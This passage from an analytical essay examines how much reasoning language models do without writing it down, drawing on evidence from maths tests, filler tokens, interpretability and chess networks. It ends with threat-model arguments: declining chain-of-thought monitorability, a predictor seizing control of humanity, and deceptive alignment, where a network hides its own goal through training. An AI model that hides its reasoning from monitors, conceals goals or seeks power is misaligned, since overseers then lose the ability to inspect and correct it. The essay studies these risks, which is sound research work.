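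Wang and colleagues' result is hard to explain by relief alone. They put each thought after the whole document, where it can't help predict anything in that document. Yet after training on 100 billion tokens, their model scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2% for a model trained on the same number of tokens of original text. The thoughts must have taught it something it could use elsewhere. That could be how to infer missing steps, but it could also just be how to write out a solution, because both models could reason in writing during the test. Nearly all the mathematics scores in these studies have the same limitation.

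Ruan and colleagues have more direct evidence. Over the rounds of their loop, the models also got better at predicting original mathematical text with no thoughts in it. This favours the second reading, because there were no written steps to do some of the layers' work. But the measurement is an average over all tokens, so the gain might come from better knowledge of mathematical vocabulary or notation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) deliberately aims for the second outcome. It gradually phases out the written thoughts during training, and in the last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction.

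Both effects could occur in the same network. Its layers would have less to compute on pages with thoughts, and it could apply what it learned there to pages without them. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could train two networks on the same documents, adding thoughts to one training set and an equal amount of other mathematical text to the other. They could then compare the networks' losses on passages without thoughts, counting only tokens such as "quarter past ten" that depend on an unwritten step. A lower loss for the network trained with thoughts would mean it had learned to do more of the reasoning in its layers, while a higher loss would mean it had come to depend on written steps.

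## How much current models work out without writing it down

The networks that learned to multiply in their layers were small and trained only on examples that researchers had prepared. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens of mixed text, so we can't infer from those experiments what commercial models can do in their layers. Researchers measure this by giving a model problems, making it answer immediately, and seeing how hard the problems can get before it fails.

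### Maths problems answered at once

The newest measurements come from a December 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how hard models are to monitor. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had managed problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. In the technical report behind the study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

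Maths is a good subject for this test because written steps matter most there. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* reviewed over 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Writing out the reasoning helped a lot with maths and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, immediate answers were almost as accurate as those with written reasoning, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

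Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran similar tests a year before AISI's report. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a post from December 2025, he estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years. The two sets of tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the jump to GPT-6 Astra looks much larger than the earlier trend would predict.

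In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American high-school math contest. Nobody timed any students in these tests either.

Memorised answers are a more serious problem, because a model that has seen the answer doesn't need to reason. When Greenblatt tried well-known collections of contest problems, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of them right immediately, and it did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. He took this as a sign of memorisation, so he put together 907 less familiar problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and obscure Hungarian contests. On these, accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose, as expected if the model was working out the answers. Opus 4.5 got 45% right immediately and 91% when it could reason in writing first.

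Two of the problems, both rated at three to four minutes, illustrate the difficulty. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right. The other asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. There are only 90 such palindromes, and eight qualify, but Opus 4.5 got it wrong. A network could check all 90 in parallel, so a shortage of layers doesn't obviously explain the failure. The model may never have learned to do this kind of count internally, whereas it could have partly recalled 105, which is a standard result.

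### Human text, or something added later

These results show that a good deal of computation fits inside the layers, but not that models learned to do it by predicting human text. All the leading models have also had reinforcement learning and have trained on text by other models, and either could produce the same ability. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and a model that takes larger steps within each pass may reach them more reliably. Training on model-written solutions with the working removed would also favor larger steps.

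The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, which looks at the stages of training separately. It measures how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the network's design were associated with better reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could instead increase control over the written chain.

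Perplexity is 2 to the power of the prediction loss in bits, so the two rise and fall together. The result is useful here because OpenAI measures perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning were the main source of unwritten reasoning, we would have less reason to expect the base model's perplexity to predict such reasoning.

One of Greenblatt's results suggests the same. He tested models on generated arithmetic such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The longest chain in this example has five operations, each needing the result of the one before. GPT-4o, which came out before OpenAI's models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, got 15.0% of such problems right when answering immediately. GPT-5.1, which came out after, got 15.7%. That training had made OpenAI's models far better at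 solving problems in writing, but apparently not at doing this arithmetic without writing. OpenAI hasn't said how similar the two base models are, and one kind of arithmetic is a narrow test, so the comparison is only supporting evidence for the newer study's findings.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link and argues that lower perplexity consistently leads to better unwritten reasoning. The post calls on other companies to publish the relationship between their base models' perplexity and their time horizons, as OpenAI has done. "Leads to" is a little strong for a correlation between models that differ in many ways at once, since a newer base model usually has a bigger network and a different training mix as well as a lower loss.

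The post mentions a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can take more serial steps per token than a standard network of the same size. If the report is right, some of the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may come from the looped design rather than from anything the model learned to do with a fixed number of layers.

Even if we could perfectly separate the training stages, we couldn't tell from perplexity whether the network learned to reason silently from human text or from model-written reasoning, because recent pretraining data contains both. A cleaner test would use a large base model trained only on text from before chatbots existed. The model wouldn't need to follow instructions, because Greenblatt's prompts begin with ten solved examples, each with an immediate answer, and a base model could continue that pattern.

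### Counting to 300 before answering

A model forced to answer immediately can do better if the prompt contains meaningless text between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers could use such filler tokens to match a chain of thought on certain tasks. But the commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them on ordinary question-answering and maths tests. The paper left open whether this was a limit of transformers or only of those models.

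Earlier models did not measurably benefit from filler text, but some recent ones do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each contest problem, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. The first model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before Greenblatt detected it.

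The table gives his results for the generated arithmetic.

| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | With the problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

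Filler can work because, according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, the network can compute something about the problem at each filler token and use the results when it answers. Filler placed before the problem would do nothing, since the computation at each token can use only the text up to that point. Repeating the question has a further advantage, because the network can use the whole question when it processes the opening words a second time.

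As the theory of padding implies, the extra positions let the model do more calculations in parallel but not more steps in sequence, which suits arithmetic with independent parts. In the expression above, 77 − −56 can be worked out at the same time as −35 × 23. Greenblatt says his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even on word problems, where the model may understand the question but lack enough computation to do the arithmetic without filler.

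A reader of the post suggested another explanation, that the extra text merely signals to the model that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt then removed the sentence that explained the filler, and Opus 4.5 still got 50.4%. When he described the numbers as distractors instead, it got 51.1%, the same as with his original wording. These results make the reader's explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Gemini 3 Pro's result is odd under either explanation. Counting cut its score by 21 points while repetition raised it by 15, so it can use extra positions, but something about the numbers evidently interfered.

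The use of filler may be only a learned habit. Greenblatt calls it a very basic form of metacognition, meaning control over one's own thinking, but a network could learn to start on an answer during easy words, as Branwen suggested, without any internal process that decides when to think. The gain is also modest. Greenblatt estimates that filler multiplies the time horizon by about 1.3, or 0.4 of a doubling, which is far less than a written chain of thought provides.

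### Combining facts that no text connects

Answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two facts. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If a model writes "86" first, it can recall one fact at a time. To answer immediately, it has to recall the age in its earlier layers and use it to look up the element in later ones.

Until recently, models seemed poor at combining facts without writing down the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the combined answer could not have appeared in their training data. For example, a model might learn that Mara Tolk is married to Ivo Renn, and separately that Ivo Renn was born in Tarsk. The models failed at questions like where Mara Tolk's husband was born. They could succeed when one of the two facts was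 real and already familiar to them, so they did have some ability to chain facts internally. The difference may be because a network can retrieve a fact that appeared thousands of times in training at several different layers, while a newly learned fact may be available only in layers that come too early to use the first result.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used real facts and found much better results:

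| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 was better than the newer Opus 4.5 at chaining facts, although Opus 4.5 did better on the maths problems. The two abilities are therefore at least partly separate, and a single figure for "unwritten reasoning" would hide the difference.

When a question uses real facts, a model may know the answer without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which appears near Johansson's name in many texts and is a good guess for a question about a host country anyway. To exclude such cases, they removed questions whose subject and answer might have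 appeared together in training. The Tesla question has less of this problem because few texts about Tesla mention radon. A model could still guess from the ages at which famous people tend to die, but with 30 or so likely ages, it would be right only about 3% of the time.

Of all the tests, the ones using these facts probably come closest to the skipped steps in everyday writing. An author who knows both facts often states only the conclusion, and predicting it takes two lookups in the right order. But chaining lookups is not planning, because it doesn't involve comparing possible actions.

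### Changing what happens inside Claude

A correct answer doesn't show how the network got it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined the internal vectors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke these vectors down into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then traced how some features activated others. Since such a trace could be wrong, they tested it by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the output changed as expected.

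In one test, researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate step, not just representing it. The trace also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same question.

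The evidence that Claude plans ahead comes from its rhyming verse. Given a line in which someone sees a carrot and has to "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

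Rhyming is the clearest case here of a model choosing where a text should go before writing the words that lead there. It also fits the argument from hidden steps unusually well. Poets often pick a rhyme first and then write the line to reach it, but the finished poem doesn't record that choice. A network that picks likely rhymes early can better predict both the middle of the line and its last word. Human verse contains a huge number of examples that need much the same computation, so a network should benefit from learning it.

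Claude 3.5 Haiku only partly meets the definition of a planner, though. It had two candidate rhymes and settled on one, but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines each would lead to. It may have picked the rhyme more strongly associated with carrots. The model had also been through the later stages of training, so the experiment can't show that learning to predict human verse was enough to produce this behavior.

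Addition shows a different kind of hidden work, with two routes running in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the total on one route and used the 6 and the 9 on the other to work out that the last digit had to be 5. Together, the routes gave 95. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the answer became 98, so the second route did determine the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, as a schoolbook would. Like the shoppers with the stockings, it gave the usual explanation for such a result instead of describing what it had computed.

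The interventions make these three cases strong evidence, but the cases were selected. The researchers say their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful trace covers only part of what the network does. The results show that a model of this kind can take intermediate steps internally and choose a word well before writing it. It is unknown how often it does either on ordinary text.

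### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for signs of planning in a much wider range of responses. They recorded a model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt and trained a probe, a very small separate network, to predict something about the response from these vectors alone. The targets were:

- the length of the response
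- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after reasoning about a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would agree with a true or false statement after discussing it

The probes did better than chance on all six, and mostly still did on a different collection of prompts. Larger models within a family gave better results. Probes trained on the model's vectors also predicted a response's length much better than the model did when asked to estimate it.

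The researchers tested four base models as well as their fine-tuned versions, which provides the study's most useful evidence on where hidden computation comes from. In the base models, probes predicted the animal, the chosen option and the correctness of the answer well above chance, but they predicted length and number of steps only weakly. Information about the later content of a response is therefore present after pretraining alone, while fine-tuning seems to add much of the information about its form. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger base models behind current systems.

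A probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model may never use. Dong and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they describe them as strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response in advance. Their paper cites earlier work showing that models' internal vectors encode more than the models actively use.

A probe can make a fair guess at the number of steps in a maths solution even if the model has not started working out the solution. A question with five quantities usually needs more steps than a question with two, and any network that processes the question properly will represent something about its complexity, which the probe can use. In the same way, a probe can guess whether the answer will be correct, because hard questions look different from easy ones.

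The probe results also call for caution more generally, because the model always picked its most probable next token, so the prompt completely determined the response. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle predict any feature of the response from the prompt's text by repeating the model's computation. The results are meaningful only because the probes were small. Dong and colleagues needed no more than 128 hidden units, which suggests the information was easy to extract from the model's internal state. The rabbit experiment gave causal evidence that a probe alone can't provide, since the model wrote a different line when researchers changed the planned word.

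### Strong chess without a search

Game records are the purest case of hidden reasoning, since they show a planner's moves but none of the planning. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known demonstration of how well a transformer can play without explicit search. Their network of 270 million weights reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It takes only the current position as input and predicts the chance of winning after each legal move. A simple program then plays the move with the highest prediction.

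The network learned from scores produced by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, rather than from the moves that people played. Stockfish searched from positions in 10 million human games and scored every legal move, and the network trained on about 15 billion of these scores. A human game record gives one move per position, made by someone who may have blundered. The scores give the results of a planner's comparison for every option, including the ones it would reject, so they reveal a large part of what an ordinary record hides. The network's results therefore don't show that a network trained on ordinary game records will learn to plan.

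In completely won positions, the network could fail to make progress toward checkmate, because it predicted a nearly 100% chance of winning for many moves and nothing committed it to one way of finishing the game. A player with a plan for checkmate would not have this difficulty. By the definition of a planner used here, part of the planning also happens outside the network, in the program that compares its predictions and picks the best.

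We can't tell from the network's rating whether it also looks ahead internally or only recognises patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested this on a different network, the one from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They ran the network without its usual search. In puzzles that needed a sequence of precise moves, they found information inside the network about the best move two turns later, and interfering with that information made the network worse at choosing its first move. This is the same kind of evidence as the rabbit experiment, and it shows that a network can look ahead in a single pass.

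But Leela's network also learned from search. During its training games, a search program examined possible continuations, and the network learned to predict which moves the program favoured. Both networks were therefore trained on a planner's conclusions, which were far more numerous and of far higher quality than any collection of human games provides. Both show that a network can learn much of what a search finds, and Leela's also shows that a network can learn to do some of the looking ahead. Neither shows that a network would learn this from human players' moves.

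## Whether working out the steps means simulating the reasoner

Current models do a good deal of computation that they don't write out, such as choosing a rhyme in advance or chaining two facts. This gives some support to the first four of the five premises. But different computations can lead to the same correct prediction, and some have little in common with the author's thinking. This counts against the fifth premise, that a network that works out an author's missing steps either simulates the author or contains a planner.

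### Four ways to predict a total

A shopkeeper adds up six prices, 8, 6, 4, 7, 9 and 3, and writes down only the total, 37. The shopkeeper does this by keeping a running total: 14, 18, 25, 34, 37. A network that sees the prices could predict the 37 in four ways:

- Recall: A regular customer buys the same six things every week, and the network has memorised the bill.
- Rule of thumb: Bills for six items in this shop usually come to between 30 and 45. If the network spreads its probability evenly over those 16 totals, its loss is 4 bits. The other three methods have a loss of zero.
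- Shortcut: The network adds pairs of prices in parallel to get 14, 11 and 12. It then adds 14 and 11 to get 25, and adds the 12. This takes three rounds of addition instead of five.
- Simulation: The network computes the same running totals as the shopkeeper, each from the one before.

Researchers could look for the intermediate numbers inside the network. The numbers 18 and 34 appear only in the running total, and 11 and 12 only when adding pairs. Finding 14 or 25 would not show which method the network used, because both methods produce them.

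They could also change one of those numbers, for example by replacing the 18 with 28. If the predicted total then rises from 37 to 47, the network was using the 18. If it stays at 37, the network represented the 18 without relying on it. This test matters because a network could compute all the running totals in parallel, directly from the prices. It would then have the same intermediate numbers as the shopkeeper, but changing the 18 would not affect the 34. By the definition used here, that is not a simulation, because the network's running totals don't depend on one another as the shopkeeper's do.

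Mistakes can test this without anyone looking inside the network. Suppose the shopkeeper believes that 8 + 7 is 16. On this bill, the running total is 18 when the 7 comes up, so the shopkeeper gets 26 instead of 25 and ends with 38. A network that simulates the shopkeeper, including this false belief, also gets 38. A network that adds pairs never adds a 7 to an 8, so it predicts 37 even if it would also get 16 for 8 + 7.

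The network has to predict mistakes on the same bills where the shopkeeper makes them, though. A network that had learned only that one in ten of this shopkeeper's totals is too high by 1 could predict errors at the right rate without predicting which bills contain them.

By these tests, Claude used a shortcut to add 36 and 59. On the question about Dallas, it both worked out Texas first, as a person likely would, and went directly to the answer, so a single answer can come from more than one of these methods.

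It makes sense to ask whether a network adds pairs or keeps a running total, because the two methods give different answers for the mistaken shopkeeper. *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* rejects this kind of distinction, arguing that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is really doing. That may be right about tasks, but adding pairs and keeping a running total are different methods for the same task.

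### Tracking a process without following it

Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that shortcuts exist for a very wide class of step-by-step processes. They studied finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states and can change state after each input.

A lamp has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. A record shows whether someone pressed the button at each of 100 moments. A person watching the lamp would keep track of its state at every moment. A transformer can get the final state with a single layer, in which attention adds up the presses and the feed-forward network checks whether the total is odd. This calculation doesn't use any of the lamp's intermediate states.

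A network needs a different trick for a corridor with walls at both ends. Suppose the corridor has four rooms, a walker starts in room 1, and a move into a wall leaves the walker in place. The moves are right, right, right, right, left, right, left, left, which take the walker through rooms 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 2. A network can find the last time the walker was at an end of the corridor (room 4, after the sixth move) and subtract the two moves to the left since then, which gives room 2. The starting room doesn't affect the answer, because three moves to the right in a row lead to room 4 from anywhere. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any length of corridor and any number of moves, if the layers are wide enough. They also found attention patterns in trained networks that picked out the walls.

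When a machine has no such trick, a network can use the doubling method from the map of towns. It works out what each pair of inputs would do to every possible state, then combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on.

Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to track the states of 19 machines over sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 networks got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, and there were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them. However, many of the runs were unstable, and the networks were trained on the correct state after every input. In another experiment, with a machine that rearranges five objects, the researchers left some of those states out of the training data. As they left out more, transformers could fail to learn the task, while an older kind of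 network that processes one input at a time still learned it. Human text that skips steps is more like this harder version.

The shortcuts for the lamp problem were less accurate on records with unusual numbers of presses. The networks had trained on records in which someone pressed the button half of the time, so over 100 moments, all but about 2 records in 1,000 had between 35 and 65 presses. A network that counts presses therefore gets almost no practice in deciding whether 90 is odd or even, whereas for someone watching the lamp, the 90th press is no harder to follow than the 50th. Accuracy also dropped on longer sequences. When the researchers had a transformer write down the state after each input and made it favour recent tokens, it learned to follow the lamp step by step and made no mistakes in either test.

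Language models learn shortcuts too. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps, as in the game with the cups. Some of the models had already been trained on ordinary text. The models consistently learned one of two methods, neither of which follows the objects from swap to swap. One combines neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, much like the method with pairs and fours. The other first works out whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects), and then combines swaps to choose among the rest.

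In principle, these results cover any process with limited memory, including a person thinking. But in the general method, the length of the network's vectors grows with the number of possible states. Someone holding ten digits in mind could be in any of ten billion states, while the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a practical shortcut for human planning. Shortcuts may still exist, since a chess player's choice often follows from the type of position, but researchers would have to find them case by case.

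### One prediction for many possible authors

A simulation of the author has another disadvantage as a way to predict. The author reasoned in one particular way, but the network has to give a probability to every conclusion that people might reach from the same text. If *z* stands for the hidden reasoning, the ideal prediction is

p(conclusion | text) = sum over *z* of p(*z* | text) × p(conclusion | text, *z*)

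Suppose that in some chess position, 60% of players would move a rook after thinking and 40% would move a pawn. One network simulates a player drawn at random, then gives 99% probability to the simulated player's move and 1% to the other. The move it favors differs from the actual player's move 48% of the time, and its average loss is about 3.2 bits. A second network gives 60% to the rook and 40% to the pawn, and its average loss is 0.97 bits. To match that, the first network would have to simulate many players in parallel and count their choices.

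If every sensible line of reasoning leads to the same answer, as with a correct bill, simulating one author is enough, but a shortcut works just as well and usually needs fewer layers. Simulation is most useful when the conclusion depends on how the author reached it and the text shows whose reasoning it is, as with a shopkeeper whose earlier bills show the false belief about 8 + 7. Nobody has measured how much text meets both conditions. Training for prediction seems to favour shortcuts and rules of thumb over simulating a reasoner faithfully.

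### Characters on the page and the network that writes them

When a model generates text, it repeatedly picks a token and runs again, following a single path. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes as janus, treats this loop as the key to understanding language models. It compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. The laws of physics govern a student who wants to pass an exam, but they don't have that aim. Similarly, a network can write both a smuggler and the customs officer who catches him without sharing the aims of either.

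The essay generalizes this into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents pursuing any goals, well or badly, up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor therefore doesn't necessarily simulate better planners, because accurately predicting a poor planner means predicting its poor choices.

According to the essay, pretraining gives the network no reason to want anything. The loss scores each guess directly, without regard to its consequences, and the guesses never become part of the text the network has to predict next. The essay contrasts this with the view that the model is an agent whose one aim is to predict well. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, and should resist being switched off, which would end its predictions. Pretraining rewards neither behavior, and janus reports seeing no sign of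 such an agent.

One reader of the essay separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that generating text is a simulation in which the text is the state and the network supplies the rule for what comes next. This is close to a description of how the software works. The second is that the network makes each prediction by running an internal model of the author. This is one version of the fifth premise. The essay offers little evidence for it, and Yudkowsky denies it, using his example of the handaxe.

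The essay also explicitly limits its picture to networks that have learned to predict and have not acquired some other objective along the way. So the picture explains why a model that writes a scheming character need not be scheming itself, but it can't rule out that training produced a network with aims of its own.

### Planning for someone else

To discuss such aims, we need to separate three possible meanings of "the model has a goal". We can use the example of a network that predicts the messages between the boat owner and the buyer.

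- It may represent a goal. Its internal vectors record that the owner wants a high price, and it therefore gives a low probability to the owner accepting 20,000. It doesn't have to compare any actions to do this.
- It may run a planner on that goal for one prediction. To predict the owner's reply, it compares accepting, refusing and making a counteroffer by what each would probably bring the owner. For the next message, it does the same for the buyer, who wants the price to be low.
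- It may have a goal of its own. Some outcome then influences its predictions no matter who is writing, even where this makes them less accurate.

A network that plans for the owner in this way contains an inner optimizer, by the definition used here, while it makes that prediction. This doesn't mean the network has its own goal of selling a boat. If researchers changed the text so that the buyer was writing, the planning would aim for a lower price, while a goal of the network's own would stay the same. It is an open question how little search toward a simulated person's goal would be enough to make a model dangerous.

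Yudkowsky has made two arguments that prediction requires some goal-directed thinking, and both can be extended to the conclusion that a predictor might seize power. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) set out the extended versions as numbered steps and try to refute them, along with four arguments by other people.

### The attention-director argument

The first argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. He argued that even this machine would need goals, because it would have to decide what to find out and how to think. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for a system that imitates people:

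1. To imitate people is to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first and then put all available resources into the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

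Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two steps. They point out that seizing resources mainly helps with long-term goals, while an accurate prediction is due almost at once. Their main objection is that the attention director would see no way to gain control of anything. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their effects, and two models would fit everything it has experienced. In Model N, the director's actions change only the computation it is part of, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In Model M, its actions change a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Model M requires an extra part to link the director's actions to the outside world, and the director has never observed such a link. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would accept Model N because it is simpler.

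They argue that Model M needs something extra even if a good predictor of people already contains a great deal about the Earth, including the computers on it. A description of the Earth covers only what actually happens. To choose an action, the director also needs information about what would happen if it did something else, and that has to be added to the description.

This rebuttal is strong for pretraining, where the network's guesses have no effect on the text it sees. But it depends on Model M being much more complex than Model N, and Cohen and Hutter don't measure the difference. A model that has read thousands of pages about how companies train and use language models might need only a small addition to connect what it read with its own outputs. The rebuttal also assumes that the director has never seen its actions affect anything outside, which stops being true once a model uses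 tools and reads the results of its own commands.

Cohen and Hutter accept the third step, but it may be the weakest one for a transformer. The network directs its attention in the technical sense that some positions take in information from others, but fixed weights determine how. Training searched for weights that direct attention usefully, so the finished network can use them without representing accurate prediction as a goal. Yudkowsky's machine was very different because it chose what to learn and rewrote its own code. A model that writes a long chain of thought and decides what to look up next is somewhat closer to it.

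### The rational-subroutine argument

The second argument starts from a short 2023 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must have the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter add that this part of the system will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people, and will do so. The post, as they cite it, does not make this second claim.

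The first claim is nearly true by definition for a system that simulates the reasoning. It is much less certain for a system that only predicts the outcome, because that system may use recall, a rule of thumb or a shortcut instead of means-end reasoning.

Cohen and Hutter make two objections to the second step. The first is that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily, and don't try to take over the world to achieve ordinary goals such as making a business trip. A network that predicts people needs this ordinary kind of planning, and would predict them less accurately if it used a planner that pursued every goal to the limit.

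Their second objection is that a planner only outputs a plan. Given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, it returns the actions it has chosen. A network might work out which emails someone who wants to manufacture computers would send, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. In the boat example, the planner might find that the owner's best move is to refuse 27,000. The plan's only effect is that the network raises the probability of the word "no".

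The second objection points to a real gap in the argument, because computing a plan is different from carrying it out. But the strength of the objection depends on what the model is connected to. If a program sends whatever emails the model writes, a plan that appears in the text is carried out. Safety then depends on the first objection being right that the plan is the kind a person would make.

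David Krueger challenged that objection in 2019. He argued that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a network that learns from people might pick up the simpler idea and plan better than they do. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data makes the two easy to tell apart, since no human has ever planned perfectly. For example, a network that predicted perfect chess would have a high loss on games full of blunders. Their reply is convincing where the training text shows people's mistakes, but less so for finished work, such as published proofs and working programs, where people have already removed most of their mistakes.

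### A goal that training would wear away

A network could also hide a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, called *deceptive alignment*, in the 2019 paper that introduced inner optimizers. The network would do what training rewards so that training leaves its goal unchanged, then pursue that goal once people put it to use. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning. They reconstruct the argument for an imitator and reply to that version.

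They say such a network would need one part that predicts people and another that holds the hidden goal. During training, the second part is useful only for passing on the first part's predictions. A fixed connection would do this equally well, so nothing in training maintains the goal, and small changes should gradually repurpose the weights that hold it. They compare this to a network that learned to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at recognising artists.

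Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It is less clear when a network uses the same weights for more than one purpose. They name recurrence and weight sharing as complications, and looped transformers have both.

The argument also doesn't apply to a planner that makes predictions more accurate. If a network uses a planner to predict boat owners and chess players, training would favor keeping it. Cohen and Hutter's reasoning suggests that a hidden goal would fade, but the machinery for pursuing goals could remain and improve.

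### Human motives or limited power

Besides these rebuttals, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator towards imitating people accurately.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter agreed with the claim in its title but not with this argument. The commenter wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do with that much power. On this view, imitators are probably safe because they are unlikely to become powerful enough to take over, and a safety case that relies on their weakness may not last.

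Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before world domination, and that a good imitator would share that attitude and gain power slowly, as people do. The first commenter answered that people gain power slowly because they can't gain it faster, and guessed that more than one person in ten would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could.

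The commenter is right that we can't infer much about people's motives when they have lacked the opportunity to act on them. This matters more if a network can plan better than the people it predicts, because it might then combine ordinary human ambition with abilities that no ambitious person has had. But the objection doesn't undermine the point about extinction, which concerns what people would accept, not what they have been able to do.

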